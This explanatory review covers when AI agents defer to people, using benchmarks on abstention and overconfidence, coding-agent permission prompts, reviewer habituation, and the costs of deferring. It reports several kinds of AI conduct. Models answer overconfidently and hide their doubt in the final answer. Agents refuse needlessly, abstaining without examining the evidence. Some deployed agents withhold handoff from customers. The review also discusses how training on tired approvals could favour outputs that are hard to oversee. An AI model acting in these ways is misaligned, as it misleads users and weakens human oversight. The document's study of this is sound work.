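A fifth task asked whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The six models tested on it escalated between 68% and 98% of cases with the hint and between 71% and 100% without it. Frequent deferral is reasonable when people disagree about the answer. But even Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models most likely to act on the other tasks, escalated 68% of these cases. A threshold measured on one kind of work is evidently a poor guide to how often the same model will defer on another.

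### Confidence inferred from behaviour

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint. If a model escalates 30% of cases without it, and also escalates 30% when given a hint that its accuracy is 85%, they conclude that the model acts as though it were 85% accurate. They compare this self-estimate with its real accuracy.

The self-estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their real accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. Self-estimates did not predict thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate and also one of the two thresholds above 100%, so it was both overconfident and reluctant to act. A weakness of the method is that it attributes every change in behaviour to confidence. If a model escalates more often just because a prompt contains less information, the method will underestimate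 the model's confidence in its accuracy.

Their theorem on the cost of bias helps to show how much this matters. An overconfident agent wastes E × (τ − p) on each case that it should have deferred, where p is its true probability of being right and τ is the threshold. If cases are spread evenly across all values of p, the average loss from an overconfidence of μ is

E × μ² ÷ 2

per case, so doubling the bias quadruples the loss. At the refund desk's $20 per error, a bias of 0.1 would waste 10 cents a request and a bias of 0.2 would waste 40 cents.

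Real biases vary from case to case, though. GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on some kinds of loan application and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some kinds of Wikipedia comment. These errors mostly cancelled out, so its average self-estimate was 80% and its average accuracy 78%, a gap that should do almost no harm by this formula. If a company moved this model from moderating comments to approving loans, it could go from acting too often to escalating too often, and a correction fitted to the comments would make its loan decisions worse.

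### Instructions and training

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether a prompt could fix this. They told two of the models that a wrong answer would be penalized four times as heavily as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the best threshold for acting. They also let the models reason at greater length before answering. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

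| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate but didn't help overall, because Qwen also escalated less. With both changes, each model still made the wrong choice on at least one case in eight, even though the hint gave the accuracy and the prompt gave the costs.

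Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with 1. The examples came from three of the main tasks and used cost ratios from 2 to 50. The model then chose correctly in 98–100% of cases, including on film ratings, a task it had not been trained on.

Without the hint, the figure fell to about 84% on the hotel and loan tasks. The model did the same calculation, and its arithmetic was correct, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At extreme cost ratios, an invented accuracy often leads to the right decision anyway, because the decision is the same over a wide range of accuracies. But at a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

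The fine-tuned model applies Chow's rule almost perfectly when someone tells it how accurate its predictions are, but nobody knows that accuracy when an agent starts work in an unfamiliar setting.

### Questions that should not be answered

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets that can't be answered from the information supplied. It gives the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Some questions lack a key fact, some rest on a false premise, and others are out of date, a matter of opinion or unsolved. The benchmark counts an "I don't know", a request for clarification or a clear caveat as abstaining.

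The 20 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, often answered when they should have abstained. They rarely made the opposite error. How often they abstained on unanswerable questions varied widely, from nearly always on a set of famous unknowns to almost never on medical cases with missing details. Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

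Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they were built from. It fell even on mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate. When one of them, s1.1, was allowed to reason for longer before answering, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and declined on another.

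The models' reasoning often contained expressions of doubt that were missing from their final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training reward, which is given for correct final answers and so favours definite ones. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped, with little increase in needless abstention.

The pattern persisted in small models in 2026. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested reasoning models from six families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. All of them abstained less reliably than the 83 human participants, even with a prompt warning that information might be missing. The models usually identified the missing information in the first quarter of their reasoning but continued reasoning anyway.

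### Abstention in newer models

The most capable models of 2026 vary much more, and some now abstain often. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question came in two versions. One listed the right answer and three wrong ones, and the other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one. Both allowed the model to abstain. The last column is approximate and is calculated from the published rates.

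| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer removed | Correct when it answered, right answer listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
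| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only five percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear for just two models, Astra and Fable 5.1. The abstention rate therefore depended far more on the model than on whether the right answer was available.

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the right answer is on the list. That seems harsh when a model can't pick out the right answer. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol answered nearly every question and got about 42% wrong, and at the refund desk's threshold of 0.9 a model like that ought to abstain on most questions. Astra's caution improved its accuracy, since it was right on about 92% of the questions it answered. Sonnet 5 abstained on nearly half of the questions and was no more accurate on the rest than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which abstained on 6%. Unless Sonnet 5 is much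 worse than Flash at questions about the Arctic, it abstained on the wrong ones. These comparisons are rough, because language models wrote and checked the questions and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

Agents can also abstain without examining the evidence available to them. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents on questions about four decades of satellite images. On questions that require recognising something in an image, GPT-6.1 Sol abstained in 30% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 39% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 43%. They usually abstained after two or three tool calls, without opening an image. When they answered, they typically made five to ten calls. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in only 4% of attempts, and it was right every time on 15 of the 28 questions that Terra declined in all three tries.

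The extra caution barely improved results on the questions that did lack evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol, Astra and Terra abstained in all 36 attempts at those questions, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol in 35. Yet GPT-6 Sol abstained in under 5% of attempts at the recognition questions. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, abstained on those more than six times as often, so updating a model can change an agent's deferral rate as much as moving the agent to a new kind of work.

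How often a model defers also depends on the software around it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested models on questions about images, some of them unanswerable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 27% of questions when it worked alone and on 64% when it was part of a sequence of cooperating agents. The sequence handled 91% of unanswerable questions correctly, up from 53% for the model alone, but accuracy on answerable ones fell from 66% to 46%.

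How often a model defers depends on the test. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) includes questions whose right answers are missing from a shared pool of options. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly answered 17% of these on a reading test and 54% on a medical one. The same model answered about 90% of the Arctic questions that had the right answer removed.

### What agents ask about

Agents that can ask users questions often ask the wrong ones. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users, who sometimes leave out some of their requirements. On tasks that involve finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said and 23% had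 nothing to do with any requirement.

The simulated users' replies also caused problems. In one case the agent asked which year the user meant. The website had data only for 2024, but all four users said 2025 or 2026, and all four runs failed. Across the benchmark, 9% of replies contradicted the task, and runs with such a reply scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. A language model played the users, and real people may know better what they want. But an agent in an unfamiliar setting may well have a user who doesn't know the setting either.

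*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes necessary details from programming tasks and lets the agent ask for them. No leading model recovered more than a fraction of the performance it had with full information. Some never noticed that details were missing, some noticed but still made mistakes, and some asked questions too broad to resolve what was missing.

### Coding agents in use

The figures from everyday use come from companies describing their own products. The most detailed are in Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, which covers interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it, and its questions increased faster with complexity than their interruptions did.

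An agent with a useful confidence signal would behave this way, but so would one that simply asked more questions of every kind on longer and vaguer tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask needlessly or at the wrong moments. The reasons people gave for interrupting provide a little more evidence. In about 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, which a well-timed question might have made unnecessary. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

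Claude Code users supervise it differently as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic's interpretation is that users shift from checking every action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the product's defaults push beginners towards approving each action, and experienced users may also take on harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions are also presumably the ones the agent serves well.

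On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Agents probably need more human involvement on complex tasks, although approving every step of a long task is hardly practical.

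Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, puts a second model between the agent and the user. According to Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, fixed rules and isolated environments handle most actions, and the second model reviews the rest, blocking about 4% of them. A blocked agent receives an explanation and can try something safer, so many blocks never reach the user. About 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Before this system, some business customers had roughly 40% of actions blocked.

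The 40% and 7% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of actions and the second is a share of chats. If each action had an independent 40% chance of being blocked, over 99% of ten-action chats would have at least one block. The improvement in uninterrupted chats could therefore be far greater than the two percentages suggest. However, the 40% comes from selected customers, while the 7% covers all chats in the new mode. Gomes and McPeak also give no catch rate, so readers can't tell how many harmful actions the second model lets through.

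### Customer service

Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* (2026) reports that the company's customer-service agents pass 32% of chats to a person. The rate held steady over five quarters while the number of chats grew 170-fold. Salesforce says the agents solved "7 out of 10" chats without human help. Because the two shares add up to slightly more than 100%, Salesforce appears to have counted every chat that didn't reach a person as solved, including those in which the customer gave up.

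A low deferral rate can mean that an agent is keeping customers from getting help. Tredger (2025), in *Agentic AI doesn't spell the end of human call centre workers*, reported Salesforce's claim that the agent on its help site resolved 85% of queries by itself. VentureBeat reported that the site at first handed only 1% of conversations to people, which the company celebrated, and that Salesforce later deliberately raised this to 5% to serve customers better. If both sets of figures describe roughly the same period, at least 10% of customers got neither a resolution nor a person.

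### Rates that can't be compared

These percentages look alike, but they count different events and divide them by different totals.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| EarthRecord, up to 43% | Agent abstains | Attempts at recognition questions |
| Anthropic, 5–9% | User interrupts the agent | Turns |
| Anthropic, 20% to over 40% | User approves all actions in advance | Sessions |
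| Gomes and McPeak, 4% | Second model blocks an action | Actions it reviews |
| Gomes and McPeak, 7% | User is interrupted at least once | Chats |
| Salesforce, 32% | Agent passes the customer to a person | Customer-service chats |

Suppose a coding agent works through 100 chats, which contain 500 turns and 5,000 actions. It asks 30 questions, two in each of 15 chats. Its deferral rate is 0.6% of actions, 6% of turns or 15% of chats, and a company could accurately report any of the three. The rate per action best measures the agent's caution at each step, while the rate per chat best indicates whether a user can leave it unattended.

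Salesforce describes its growth figure in two ways. The main publication says agents handled 170 times more chats, while a companion page, *Agentic Enterprise Index Second Edition*, says the *share* of customer-service sessions handled by agents grew by that factor. The second version is possible only if agents started with less than 0.6% of sessions.

Few published figures compare the same agent in familiar and new settings, which would show how a shift affects deferral in practice. Anthropic compares simple tasks with complex ones, but different people chose them. Salesforce's figure held steady at 32% while the average agent went from using two skills to six, but this is weak evidence that agents coped well with new work. The index includes only businesses that had agents running in every month, so it leaves out any that gave up because their agents handed over too much.

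A steady deferral rate wouldn't be conclusive even if every business were included, because errors on the cases an agent handles itself don't affect the rate. For example, the refund desk's deferral rate stayed the same when its policy on opened software changed.

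## What frequent requests do to the people who answer them

Experiments and usage records now give some idea of how much less carefully a reviewer reads the five-hundredth request than the first. Most of the calculations so far have assumed no difference.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

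Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the check allowed. They refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level.

Several caveats apply to these numbers. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people presumably read more carefully when their own database is at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic was also justifying a product change, and it had designed the automated check to block destructive commands like these.

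The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret than the overall result. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic does not say that it assigned the number of earlier prompts at random. People who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they may make up a larger share of the testers who reached 50. If half the testers always caught 30% of dangerous commands and the other half caught 4%, the average would be 17%. For it to drop to 5% without anyone's attention declining, 96% of the testers who reached 50 prompts would have to come from the less careful half. That seems too extreme to explain the whole fall, but a milder difference could explain part of it.

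The 17% may matter more. Testers approved five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had had little time to get tired, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures in this study.

### Tiredness and crowding

Fatigue in the strict sense builds up with time on a task and goes away with rest. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, looked for it among 226 people who sorted 150 pictures of galaxies that a classifier had deferred to them. Accuracy was about the same in the first, second and third batches of 50. The researchers had chosen 150 pictures partly to avoid tiring anyone, and the best performers earned a bonus, so the result shows only that making 150 quick decisions in a row doesn't have to tire people.

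Hospitals and clinics have a much longer record of this problem. Their software interrupts clinicians with drug warnings and reminders about recommended care. Earlier studies found that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

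Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer alerts, which suggests that workload alone was not the cause. But the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. By that estimate, a clinician who gets five reminders per visit accepts them at 49% (0.7²) of the rate of one who gets three, and so accepts about 18% fewer in total.

This comparison is also between different people, although Ancker and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were. The number of patients a doctor sees in a year is a crude measure of how tired the doctor is at the end of an afternoon. Many overrides are correct because the doctor knows something the software doesn't, so a lower acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean worse medicine.

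The timing and quality of alerts matter as well as their number. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. A coding agent's permission prompts also often appear while the user is thinking about something else. One interviewee reported no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that staff had stopped relying on them, a problem that would look like success in a survey that measured only fatigue.

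### Getting used to harmless requests

Habituation is a weaker response to something that keeps happening without consequence. Unlike tiredness, it can last from one day to the next. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Their repeated approvals may have come from habit or a need to get on with the work, even though they looked like growing trust in the agent.

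The clinical evidence for habituation is mixed. Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance dropped by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode later copies 88% of the time, compared with 52% if they had accepted the first. But overriding a repeat is often sensible, for instance when the patient has already been vaccinated elsewhere. They also tracked six new reminders to see whether responses wore off. Only the flu vaccine reminder showed an early peak and then a decline, and demand for that vaccine is seasonal anyway. But in an earlier study they cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell steadily from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

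Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same pattern among 400 code reviewers on GitHub, following them through 11,429 reviews of changes proposed by coding agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% of the time in the last tenth. Their comments fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of changes written by humans in the same repositories fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything.

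Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the results, mainly because comments declined as approvals rose. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers have less to say about code with fewer problems. The researchers had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that the agents may have improved. They found that approval tracked a reviewer's own experience more closely than the date, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. The agents' work could still have improved for individual reviewers, because people who work with an agent for months can learn to give it better instructions.

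### Missing what is rare

People miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, even if they are rested and trying. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for a target. The searchers missed 30% of targets when targets appeared in 1% of the images, but only 7% when they appeared in half, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which also lists many later replications.

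Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers when they read a set with many more cancer cases. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players screen luggage for 78 kinds of illegal items, some extremely rare.

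| Search | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory images (50% or 1% with a target) | 7% | 30% |
| Mammograms read by experts | 12% | 30% |
| Luggage game (items in over 1% or under 0.15% of cases) | 8% | 73% |

Part of this is a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose that a share π of requests is harmful, that approving a harmful one costs M, and that refusing a safe one costs F. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost down should refuse when

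Pr(evidence | harmful) ÷ Pr(evidence | safe) > (1 − π)/π × F/M

If approving a harmful request is as bad as refusing a safe one, refusal is justified on evidence that favours harm by 1 to 1 when half of requests are harmful, but it takes 99 to 1 when only 1% are. Suppose a reviewer misses 7% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 7% of safe ones when half of requests are harmful. Under the usual bell-curve model of such judgements, if only 1% were harmful, the same reviewer would make the fewest mistakes by using a threshold that lets about half of the harmful requests through.

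That policy is bad if a harmful command does far more damage than a needless refusal. When M is 99 times F, the reviewer should go back to the 1-to-1 standard. But someone clicking through prompts sees the effect of a refusal at once, because the agent stops working, and may not see the damage from a bad approval for months.

Inattention and haste probably contribute too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the missed rare targets to wandering attention. In some experiments, people have caught their own misses when they could correct their last answer, which suggests they had rushed. However, rushing isn't always visible. In *No stone unturned* (2026), people had to uncover parts of a display to search it, and they missed rare targets more often than common ones even though they searched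 for as long and uncovered as much. A company that monitors review times to check its reviewers' attention could therefore miss the problem.

The effect is hard to remove. Researchers have tried measures such as having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Of seven such attempts described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one improved detection, and it also increased false alarms. Asking more people can make detection worse. If each reviewer misses 60% of harmful requests, a majority vote among three independent reviewers misses 65%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that extra opinions usually helped in data labelling, but not in a condition where individual labellers already missed more than half of the rare cases.

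All of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures, which is different from reading a shell command. Even with pictures, Pesenti and colleagues found the reverse effect. When nine galaxies in ten were smooth, people classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% when the two types were equally common. After a long run of "smooth", they seemed to doubt that the next answer could be the same, and switched. Nobody had told them that one type would be more common, and neither type was a danger to look out for. A Claude Code user, by contrast, knows that nearly every prompt is harmless, so the experiments on rare targets are probably the better guide.

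In either case, how well people judge deferred cases depends on which cases the agent defers. When the refund agent defers only its 200 hard requests, 60 of its proposed decisions (30%) are wrong. When it defers all 1,000 requests, 76 (7.6%) are wrong. An agent that becomes too cautious in a new setting gives its reviewers more to read, and the errors are easier to miss because they make up a smaller share of the decisions.

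### Trusting the proposal

Permission prompts could trigger automation bias, where people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and anchoring, where they tend to stay close to the first answer they see.

One recent measurement suggests that these biases do less harm than their names imply. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a model had passed to people because its confidence was low. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had right and by 5.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, on questions it had wrong. Seeing the assistance did not make people less accurate, but it gave little or no help on most of the questions because the model was wrong on 76 of the 122.

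People can also misplace their trust because the approval prompt gives them nothing to check. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds uninformative prompts in 31 of them. For example, a command that runs a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Even a well-rested reviewer would have trouble judging such a prompt. Uninformative prompts explain less of the result with the 1,053 testers, whose prompts showed clearly dangerous commands.

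People who review code carefully don't necessarily review approval prompts with the same care. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents.

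Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve actions without scrutiny for four of the seven types, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The data are self-reported, and inspecting diffs may only be a sign of a careful person, but the result is consistent with the idea that reviewers do better when they have something concrete to look at.

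Checking can also create false confidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no error message, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change.

### Losing the skill to judge

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine needs help. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" in the same way when people supervise AI agents.

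They argue that the design of the job requires an agent's user to pursue a goal while also checking each step for accuracy and safety, even though the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users respond with shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because the agent does the work, users also lose track of the details and gradually lose the knowledge they would need to step in, which beginners may never acquire.

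Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers train models partly on human approval, and tired people approve what is fluent and easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of good work, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful review even harder. Even if nobody intends it, this happens whenever the measured target (approval) differs from the intended one (correct actions that someone has scrutinised).

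The first part of the argument has good support. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents generate. Half said that agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The evidence for lost skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of these measures whether someone has become worse at catching an agent's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop only as a possibility.

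The evidence that skill matters is stronger than the evidence that it declines. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Of the sessions that ran into trouble, 15% ended in verified success when the user seemed to be an expert in the task, compared with 4% when the user seemed to be a novice. Claude rated both the expertise and the outcome. If experts do lose skill through disuse, the loss would be serious. Some developers already guard against it. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they choose to work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

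Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. They may learn which requests deserve attention, or they may turn the requests off. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months and plant known errors. Yu and colleagues followed reviewers over time but couldn't tell good approvals from bad ones, and Anthropic planted errors but tested each person in a single session.

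### What an approval rate can show

Because most of Claude Code's permission prompts are probably safe, the 97% approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, and a short calculation shows how weak. If a share π of prompts is harmful, c is the catch rate and f is the share of safe prompts that people refuse, then

approval rate = 1 − π × c − (1 − π) × f

If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who refuses only the harmful ones approves 99.9% of prompts, and one who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. Users actually refuse 3%. At that frequency, nearly all of the prompts they refuse must be harmless requests that they didn't want for some other reason, and their refusal rate would hardly change if they missed every harmful one.

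The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than individual commands, though plans may also contain more to disagree with. Either way, the rejection rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that users approve whatever they are shown.

Many users have stopped answering permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule allowing certain shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Nurses have done something similar with patient monitors. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review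 of earlier research, describes hospitals where staff disabled or avoided alarms because the constant alerts had exhausted them.

Turning prompts off removes the user's chance to catch a dangerous command, but this may make little difference if users catch few of them anyway. Of the 290 reports of file damage, 80 (28%) involved automatic approval, which is close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts bypassed. The comparison is rough because the reports also cover other products, but it doesn't show that bypassing prompts is much more dangerous than clicking through them.

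People who stop approving each step may also be supervising in another way. In the 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of a computational biology laboratory, describes three practices other than approving steps: auditing the results afterwards, monitoring the agent as it works, and steering it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupt more often than beginners.

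This reply to the pessimists is only partly convincing. If people were replacing one kind of supervision with another, developers who gave their agents more freedom should have had more safeguards. Wu and colleagues tested 110 combinations of activity and safeguard and found no such relationship in any. Instead, developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to scrutinize the remaining requests less. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

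A developer who follows the general direction of the work by reading the plan and checking the result can stop an agent that is solving the wrong problem, but a single bad command in a sensible plan may do its damage before anyone looks. Developers most often said they had intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%). About half as many (34%) had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

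## The deferral rate at which an agent stops being worth running

An agent can defer so often that it no longer covers its running cost, that its reviewers fall behind, or that they stop examining what it sends them. These limits depend on different things, so they rarely fall at the same deferral rate. At the refund desk, a team of ordinary size runs out of time when the agent defers 25% of requests, but the agent covers its running cost until it defers 75%.

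### Break-even coverage

The refund desk's costs have so far left out the cost of running the agent. Let a be that cost per case. The agent has to examine a case before it can defer it, so the shop pays a on every case, including those that go to a person. With coverage φ, selective risk R, error cost E and labour cost L, the average cost per case is

a + φ × R × E + (1 − φ) × L

If people do all the work, the cost is L. The agent is therefore cheaper when

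φ > a ÷ (L − R × E)

provided that L is greater than R × E. The right-hand side is the break-even coverage.

Suppose the agent costs $0.40 a request to run. A review costs $2, and each request the agent handles carries $0.40 of expected error (2% of $20), so handling a request saves $1.60. The agent has to handle 0.40 ÷ 1.60, or 25%, of requests to pay for itself, so it loses money if it defers more than 75%. In its home market, where it defers 20%, a day's 1,000 requests cost $1,120 instead of the $2,000 the shop would spend without the agent. In the new market, where it defers 80%, they cost $2,080, which is $80 more than without the agent, even though every deferral is correct.

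If R × E is greater than L, the agent loses money on each case it handles, whatever its coverage. At the refund desk, this happens when selective risk passes 10%. An agent with accurate scores that follows Chow's rule can't reach that point, because it keeps only cases with an error probability of at most L/E. The overconfident agent in the new market had a selective risk of 24.4% and lost $2.88 per request compared with a review, so it should have deferred more.

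Some running costs, such as maintenance and monitoring, are fixed. If the $400 a day doesn't depend on volume, it comes to $1.60 per request in a market with only 250 requests a day, and the break-even coverage rises to 100%. New markets often start small, so a cautious agent is harder to justify there.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) measured the losses from deferral before and after a shift. Its model uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River at The Dalles is above 18°C, which can harm salmon. The paper counted a missed warm day as equal to 100 reviews and a false alarm as equal to three. At The Dalles, Chow's rule sent 31% of days to a reviewer, for a total loss equal to 0.416 reviews a day. At ten other river stations, the model was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. A detector of unfamiliar inputs flagged every day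 at every station, so a person reviewed everything, for a loss of one review a day.

Deferring everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, assuming the reviewer made no mistakes and had unlimited time. But the model contributed nothing under that policy, so any running cost would have made it a loss.

### When reviewers run out of time

Suppose the refund shop expects 200 deferrals a day and employs enough reviewers for 250. When deferrals reach 800, the backlog grows by 550 a day. After a five-day week, 2,750 requests are waiting, which is 11 days' work. Even a single day at 800 takes 11 working days to clear once deferrals return to 200, because the team has only 50 reviews a day to spare for the extra 550.

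Delays build up before the team reaches its capacity, because requests arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to work that people share with AI systems:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, and c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). The table treats the refund team as a single reviewer who completes 250 reviews in an eight-hour day, and it uses c² = 1.

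| Deferral rate | Deferrals per day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 8 minutes |
| 22.5% | 225 | 17 minutes |
| 24% | 240 | 46 minutes |
| 24.9% | 249 | 8 hours |
| 25% or more | 250 or more | Grows without limit |

A rise of four percentage points, from 20% to 24%, multiplies the wait by six.

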